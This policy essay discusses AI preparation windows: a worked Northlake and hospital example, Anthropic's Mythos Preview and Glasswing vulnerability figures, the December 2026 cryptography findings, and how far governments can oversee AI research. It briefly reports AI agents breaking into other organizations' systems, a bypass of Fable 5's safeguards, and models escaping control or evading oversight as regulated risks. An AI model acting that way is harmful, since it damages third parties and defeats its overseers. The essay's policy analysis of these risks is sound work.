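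Early information and gradual release both give people longer to adapt, but Bernardi and colleagues don't expect information alone to be enough. Someone also has to pay for the response, coordinate it and check that it works. They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner called the window an "adaptation buffer". She argued against trying to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely. A government can track the few computing clusters able to train the very best model. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, keeps getting cheaper, so the government would have to watch more and more people. Toner would rather delay the spread for a limited time and use that time to prepare. Better forecasts would also help, because people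 could start preparing earlier.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* has since criticized restrictions more strongly. It calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. It argues that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to adopt harsher, less effective measures.

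Toner also wants heavy investment in resilience, so the practical disagreement is about how much a delay would help, which depends on how long defenders need to prepare. A few extra months would help defenders far more if they were a few months from being ready than if they were five years away.

### A worked example

Suppose Northlake is eight months ahead of its followers, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. The ability to break into hospital record systems is 20 months of progress beyond the followers' present level, and so 12 months beyond Northlake's. A hospital needs 12 months to replace its system, and starts on the day Northlake reaches the capability and announces it.

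If Northlake works at *l* times the normal pace and the followers work at *f* times the normal pace, Northlake arrives in month 12/*l* and the followers arrive in month 20/*f*. The hospital then has 20/*f* − 12/*l* months to do 12 months of work. In the last row of the table, the followers instead copy Northlake, so they stay eight calendar months behind it however fast it moves.

| Who speeds up | Northlake arrives | Followers arrive | Hospital is ready | Result for the hospital |
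|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months too late |
| Only Northlake, to double pace | Month 6 | Month 20 | Month 18 | 2 months to spare |
| Northlake and its followers, both to double pace | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 18 | 8 months too late |
| Northlake, to double pace, with followers copying | Month 6 | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 months too late |

Acceleration helps the hospital if only Northlake speeds up, because the warning comes six months sooner and the followers arrive no earlier than before. This is the best argument for letting a careful leader speed up, but it holds only if the followers keep almost exactly their original pace. If they speed up by 11%, they arrive in month 18 and the hospital loses its two spare months. If they speed up by 25%, they arrive in month 16 and the hospital is two months late.

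When every developer doubles its pace, Northlake is still ahead by eight months of normal progress, but its followers now cover that distance in four months. To be ready in time, the hospital would have to work three times as fast as before. Even if AI doubled the hospital's speed too, the job would take six months and finish two months late.

With copying, the hospital is as late as it would have been without acceleration. But the danger arrives in month 14 instead of month 20, which matters to anyone who can start preparing before Northlake announces anything. A hospital that trusted a forecast and started today would finish in month 12. That is early enough unless everyone doubles their pace, in which case the hospital would be two months late instead of eight.

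The hospital loses time in every case if Northlake keeps its discovery secret. If Northlake alone speeds up and stays silent for three months, the hospital starts in month 9 and finishes in month 21, a month late, even though Northlake's technical lead hasn't changed.

### What the example leaves out

A model may find flaws well before it can carry out a long attack, so people can reasonably disagree about when the window for preparing opened. The window can also close gradually or all at once. A follower with its own safeguards may add little danger, but one that publishes its model's weights exposes the hospital immediately.

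Preparation also comes in degrees. A half-finished upgrade may protect the hospital's most important records, and a hospital that finishes two months late may be lucky enough to avoid an attack.

The example assumes a steady pace, so it also leaves out a problem with repeated threats. Suppose dangerous capabilities lie 12 months of normal progress apart. At the normal pace, a hospital that needs a year to prepare for each one could deal with them in turn. At double pace, a new one appears every six months, so the hospital has to prepare for two at once with the same staff. Toner has this worry about very fast progress. She writes that she wouldn't much like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

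The example covers only misuse of a capability after it spreads. Northlake's own agents could harm the hospital before any follower caught up, as OpenAI's unreleased agents harmed Hugging Face in July. Toner excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control from her argument because people have long experience adapting to the misuse of new tools, but no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

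### Who got Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of selling it, Anthropic gave selected organizations access for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing. The program's approximately 50 partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

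In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, Anthropic explained its decision to limit access to the model. It wrote that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model, and that other developers would soon have equally capable ones. Anthropic was treating its lead as time to prepare, and because it announced the capability along with the program, even those outside the program could start preparing.

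The choice of partners made sense if the aim was to protect as many people as possible quickly, because one fix to a browser or an operating system can protect billions of users. But users still have to install the fix, which Anthropic acknowledged often takes a long time. A hospital with an old record system might have software that nobody updates any more.

On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project. It said the first group had included few organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. The new organizations had to meet security requirements before they got access, and a week after the announcement Anthropic released a Mythos model to the public with some safeguards. Those sectors therefore had little or no time to use the model before the public could.

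Outsiders still had time to prepare after the June 9 release, because attackers had to get past the safeguards. The release may even have been outsiders' first real chance to use a model of this kind to check their own systems. But public access wasn't guaranteed. At one point the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

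Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. The two rounds included about 200 partners. Even if only 100,000 needed access, the partners would make up about one in 500 of them.

### How much defenders fixed

The more than ten thousand serious flaws found in Glasswing's first weeks were in the partners' own software, which they could repair themselves. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. A window of a few weeks was clearly useful to a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and employs people to repair it.

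Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged about 91% of the flaws they checked to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical.

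Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and the maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. It gave good reasons not to conclude too much from the 14%: many reports were recent, the usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after its discovery, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also said the volume of reports was a problem, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

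The 90 days for those early reports had run out by November 2, and outsiders disagreed about the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) reported the number of fixes in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

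Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 flaws makes the repair work look worse than it was. The 217 were only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the 37,966 to maintainers, across 680 projects, so they could not have repaired them all. The better measure is 629 out of 5,087, or 12%.

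This is close to May's 14%, although that figure covered only serious flaws. Maintainers were fixing far more flaws in total, but the number of reports was growing about as fast. Neither figure includes flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners quietly fixed in their own products, so the ledger can't measure Glasswing as a whole.

Anthropic estimated that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The average project in the November figures had received seven or eight reports, so a lone volunteer who handled them one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks.

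Volunteers also had to work out which reports deserved their time. Cornelißen recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer program curl, spent hours examining five "confirmed" Mythos findings and found that only one was a real flaw, of low severity. After a later batch, according to VulnCheck, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2% applied only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total.

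The growing load of software flaw reports comes from many places besides Anthropic. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, reports that the public catalog of software flaws gained 88,601 entries in 2026 through October 29, 125% more than in the same period of 2025. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

Checking findings more carefully before contacting maintainers seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own much smaller service checked and reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in that number being high, and the projects may have been easier to work with.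 But checking also takes people, and Anthropic calls human review its rate-limiting step.

VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a reason to sound dismissive of a competing source, but the count should still be taken seriously. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because exploitation would also be low if defenders fixed the flaws in time. It also leaves out any flaws that attackers found themselves and nobody has traced.

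### How soon others caught up

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That forecast was too slow for the ability to build complete attacks, since Z.ai had roughly matched Mythos Preview by August and OpenAI's Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by September 1. Defenders worried mainly about long, complicated break-ins may have had more time, because Z.ai's model still trailed the best closed models on a broader index of hacking skills.

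For building attacks, the window that opened on April 7 was therefore roughly four months long. Holding the model back did give people time to prepare, but that time helped some far more than others. Mozilla could use four months very well. The lone volunteer with an average share of the reports would have needed nearly all of it, even if every report had arrived on the first day. The county hospital would have needed eight more months.

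The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger may be another sign that the time to prepare was running out. VulnCheck counted two in September and more than 1,600 in November. It had warned that the longer findings sat unreported, the more likely someone else was to find them first. Some of the rise may be delayed bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But if friendly researchers were finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models could have found them too.

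Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried to warn slower organizations early enough for them to act. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with old weaknesses that AI can uncover. A hospital that needs a year to prepare could be ready in time if it started now and had the money. But it would have to act on a forecast, and the NCSC complains that organizations have underinvested even in protection against familiar threats.

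### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information using mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve, and the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

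The companies told the US government about the weaknesses first, reporting them "promptly" and consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC learned about the weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. The public got its first hint on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster replacement of existing cryptography.

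The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and neither they nor the US government named the affected algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long officials knew before banks and hospitals heard anything, or how much time passed between the two discoveries. The time between the discoveries matters because it would directly measure one capability lag.

Secrecy also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a possible future attack against the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to that research, as many readers must have done. A defender who made the same link might have hesitated to adopt the new standards, even though the NSA wanted defenders to move to them. The NCSC confirmed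 the next day that the new threat concerned other algorithms already in use.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, writes that people without details of the research speculated in increasingly dire terms, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. He adds that it is still unclear whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

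Withholding the method was still reasonable, because defenders can act without it. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Engineers can also follow the NSA's advice without knowing what the models found. The agency advises organizations to list where they use the older type of cryptography, update the systems that manage their keys, move their web services to a newer protocol, and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.

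Other developers learned from the announcement that there was something to find, and knowing this can by itself speed up a search. The companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones. Two of them had already reached such results independently.

The time migration takes is a much bigger problem. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Google's target is 2029. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the goal of the American and British authorities. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that migration would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff.

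The start of 2031 is about 49 months after the joint statement. By the longest estimates, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by around ten months. If another developer found the same weaknesses ten months after the statement, an organization on the official schedule would still have 39 months of migration ahead. How bad that would be depends on whether the weaknesses can support a practical attack, which only the companies and the governments they informed can judge.

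It is already too late to protect some information. ABC News also reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New cryptography protects only what an organization sends after adopting it, so it can't protect a medical record that someone copied last year.

### Threats without a quick fix

Many defenders had far too little time to prepare, even though Mythos Preview and the cryptographic findings are both fairly favorable cases for a preparation window. Once someone has written a software fix, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort. Replacing cryptography takes work at every site, but cryptographers had already designed the replacements because they were worried about quantum computers.

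Defenders against an engineered virus may have no existing fix to copy and no ready replacement to use. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may strongly favor the attacker. They write that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model had helped design. The leader's technical advantage, which helped Mozilla so much, could therefore be of little use against such agents.

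Warnings about biological threats are also harder to give. When Anthropic finds a flaw in a browser, it can privately tell the browser's maker, which can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that way. A detailed account of an easier way to obtain a dangerous pathogen would help an attacker more than a hospital. The cryptography disclosure is a partial model, with the developer giving the details to a government and the public hearing only what to do. In that case, however, officials could point to a specific replacement.

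The most useful preparations for biological threats are probably those that work regardless of the pathogen. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and that this is only a sketch. Pilz and colleagues similarly propose controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis, which would hinder an attacker no matter which AI model gave the advice.

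These measures can begin before any model has the capability, and they may need to. If such a program takes 36 months in the worked example with no acceleration, a government that waits for Northlake's announcement in month 12 will finish in month 48, 28 months after the followers get the capability. Starting today would still leave it 16 months late. A longer lag would help, and leaving dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models might lengthen it somewhat, but no lag measured so far is nearly long enough.

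Toner thought in 2025 that the window to prepare for AI that can help novices make known pathogens had already opened. She cited OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help them do so. If she was right, governments have already used up more time than software maintainers had in total to prepare with Mythos Preview.

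## How far can governments oversee AI-driven research?

Governments learn about AI research inside companies mostly from the companies' own reports, and few governments have staff who could check those reports. In June 2026 the US government showed that it can get a model taken off the market within hours. But it acted over hacking rather than the speed of research, and no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

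No government has all the abilities it would need to oversee AI-driven research. A government would have to detect a speed-up inside a company before the resulting models are released, and have its own experts to judge how dangerous the speed-up is. It would also need the power to stop or slow the work, and some way of dealing with foreign developers and open-weight releases.

### What American states can see

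California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers AI research inside a company. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover their internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

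The law doesn't treat faster research as a danger in itself. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve mass-casualty weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers must report certain safety incidents within 15 days, but these don't include a doubling of the pace of research.

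An acceleration threshold could still become binding if a developer wrote it into the framework it must legally follow. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

SB 53 lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public, but sensibly makes an exception when the only other source is another AI model. So Northlake couldn't disregard the risk from dangerous information its hospital-hacking model provides just because a rival's model also provides it. But the law doesn't require Northlake to consider whether the county hospital will be ready when rivals catch up.

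California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law closely, including on internal use. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. New York is also creating an office for AI oversight in its Department of Financial Services. That office may have more expertise than California's emergency planners.

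Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could check claims that California has to take on trust, but the audits don't begin until 2028. By then, a developer that had been working at double its old pace since early December 2026 would have made as much progress as it previously would have in about 26 months.

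### Europe's hold on the market

The European Union has stronger powers over models that companies sell than over models they use only internally. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code lists automating AI research and development among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks.

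Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers depend on a company placing its model on the European market. Developers should assess risks throughout a model's life under the Code, so the Code covers a model in training that the company intends to sell. It probably doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2 if it isn't released, even though such a model could greatly speed up research.

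The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, including open-weight models. But efficient training can keep a capable model below the computing thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over half the computation set by the European threshold and about a seventeenth of that set by California's. The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold on other grounds. However, withdrawing a model from the market doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded.

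The Code also exempts a company from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. If another developer released a stronger open-weight model, Northlake could stop guarding its own weights to the Code's standard. The exemption covers only security, so Northlake would still have to manage other risks, such as its own model escaping control.

### Government testers without legal powers

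CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can't require access to a model or block its release.

In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $250,000 a person in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. If the institute instead spent it all on AI at list prices, it would cover about 17 researchers for a working year, each using as much as OpenAI's median researcher. CAISI may have more money now, but a testing agency with a budget of that size couldn't repeat much of a leading company's research.

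UK AISI has had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times as much, and more than 100 technical staff. It is probably the government body best able to judge a frontier model independently. It has tested unreleased models since 2024, but only with the developers' agreement. Both institutes can examine an open-weight model without permission, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then the model is public.

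President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that gave the federal government a larger role in testing models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a pre-release review window, which can last up to 30 days according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House completed the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still unpublished.

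The review could easily miss an acceleration in research. Suppose Northlake finishes training a model in January and releases it in April, and the government gets access in March. By then Northlake's researchers have been using the model for two months. And because the tests concern hacking, a model could get unremarkable results and still be excellent at improving AI.

### Stopping a model with export controls

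Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone, and did so that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

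Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic believed the technique was narrow and that people could use it to get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It complained that the letter gave no details, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just very hawkish about national security.

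The department lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

The government can stop a release, at least when the company complies. But it published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to tell how well it had judged the danger. Export controls are also poorly suited to slowing research. Northlake could obey an export-control order and still let its American staff use the model to build the next one. Losing the help of its foreign researchers might slow it down a lot, but only as a side effect. The controls also do nothing about a model that a foreign company trains itself.

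### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

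The monitoring should happen during training as well as deployment, so a company that followed the accord well might notice an acceleration early. But the reports go to the board committee, not to the government, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

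### The bills in Congress

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others introduced on July 23. It came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill scales its duties to the size of the developer. These duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

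The bill would also replace state laws on frontier AI with national standards. An earlier draft, from June, would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill on Capitol Hill, which Politico published on October 16. It would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a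 federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The evaluators who check developers' models would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but it would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

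Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, which is a serious weakness if AI progress is speeding up.

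*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft bill was an early translation of the company's policy ideas and didn't include everything it wanted. He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse but must be usable in an emergency, as with workplace dangers. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the draft left export controls in place. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

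Mowshowitz finds the workplace comparison unconvincing because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He wants the government to be able to take a model down and defend the decision in court afterward. He points out that officials can already get a temporary order under the workplace law without notifying the employer. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

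The June episode makes Anthropic's worry about abuse reasonable, and a formal process would be better than an unexplained letter. But the test of imminent harm is poorly suited to accelerating research. A model that doubles the pace of research may not be about to hurt anyone, but it could help build a more dangerous model months later. By the time that danger counts as imminent, the government may have lost the chance to slow the research that produced it.

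Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. If Congress passed either bill, though, it would have to take care not to lose California's reports on internal use without an equivalent replacement.

### Agreements between countries

No national law can do much about a foreign developer that doesn't need the country's market. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could give early warning if an AI system escaped or attacked something across a border. It would reveal a research speedup at a Chinese or American company only if that company's government knew about it and chose to disclose it.

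Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and Meta did not sign. Neither did Google, which owns Google DeepMind, or China, where most of the best open-weight models are developed.

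On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

### Are existing powers enough?

Opponents of new rules can point out that the United States stopped Fable 5 without a new law, and that British and American experts have tested unreleased models without forcing anyone to hand them over. An expert agency can also change its tests much faster than a legislature can change a statute. A threshold written into law in 2024 might already fail to cover efficient models.

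Early rules could also hurt defenders. The June order cut off both people who might misuse the models and people who were using them to find flaws in their own software. If the government had delayed the announcement of Mythos Preview and defenders' access to it for a 30-day review, defenders would have lost about a quarter of the four months they had before a comparable Chinese model arrived.

This is a good argument against slow, rigid rules about releases. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report what is happening inside them, because telling a government that research has doubled in speed doesn't take a model away from any defender. Reporting does take staff time and risks leaking sensitive details, but a company that already tracks its own pace could report the main figure with little extra work.

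Voluntary access also depends on good relations between the government and the developer. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic is challenging that decision in court. A government shouldn't have to rely on goodwill to learn that research is speeding up dangerously at a company it is in a dispute with.

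A government with the power to intervene may not want to use it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown at the leading companies would probably affect the whole economy. He also sees a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone. Amodei wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but no American law yet includes them.

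The table scores each instrument as of early December 2026. The scores for the two bills assume that Congress passes them as drafted.

| Instrument | Sees acceleration before release? | Judges it with government staff? | Can stop or slow the work? | Reaches foreign developers and open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly, through summaries of internal risk assessments | Barely | No, only fines | Barely |
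| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Partly, much as in California | Partly, through a new office | No, only fines | Barely |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Partly, once audits begin in 2028 | No, relies on outside auditors | No direct power | Barely |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly, for models meant for the European market | Yes, with outside experts if needed | Yes, for models on the European market | Partly, but can't recall downloads |
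| CAISI and the June executive order | Partly, if the developer agrees; the order's tests focus on hacking | Yes, at CAISI and the NSA | No | Partly, by testing open weights after release |
| US export controls | No | Unclear | Yes, by restricting who can use a model | No |
| White House accord | No, companies report to their own boards | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Partly, through audits and risk assessments | Partly, but relies on outside evaluators | More easily than under Anthropic's draft, according to critics | Barely |
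| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly, with some provisions for automated research | Barely, relies on self-certified evaluators | Only through a court, for imminent harm | Barely |
| UK AISI | Partly, if the developer agrees | Yes | No | Partly, by testing open weights after release |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | No | Partly, through contact between the two governments |
| Paris Call | No | No | No | Partly, but without the US, China, Google or Meta |
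| UN framework | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

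## Should a well-prepared developer slow down because others are unprepared?

Other people's lack of preparation can be a reason for a well-prepared developer to carry on, because less careful companies may take the lead if it stops. It can also be a reason to slow down, because carrying on brings forward capabilities that unprepared hospitals and governments will soon have to face. Anthropic has acted on both arguments in 2026. In February it rewrote its safety policy so that it would not have to stop alone, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model.

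A third view is that a developer is responsible only for what it controls. Amodei takes roughly this position on legal liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". On that basis, Northlake, the imaginary company with the hospital-hacking model, would owe the county hospital nothing if an attacker used another developer's open-weight model.

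That seems fair as a rule for who pays for the damage after an attack. It is less useful for deciding how fast to work, because besides its own safeguards, Northlake controls when it trains a model, how much it publishes and whether it warns anyone. It may not control a rival's carelessness, but it partly controls when the rival has something to copy.

### Why a careful developer might carry on

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defends carrying on much more fully than the policy does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

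Karnofsky therefore rejects a common description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating, but who each fear being the only one to try. If that were right, a company might win the others over by showing that it could be trusted. Karnofsky thinks some rivals, whom he doesn't name, don't want a slowdown, so showing good faith would just help them catch up.

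Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone else. A developer can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can prove they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused in this "grey zone" to look deluded, and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and hire.

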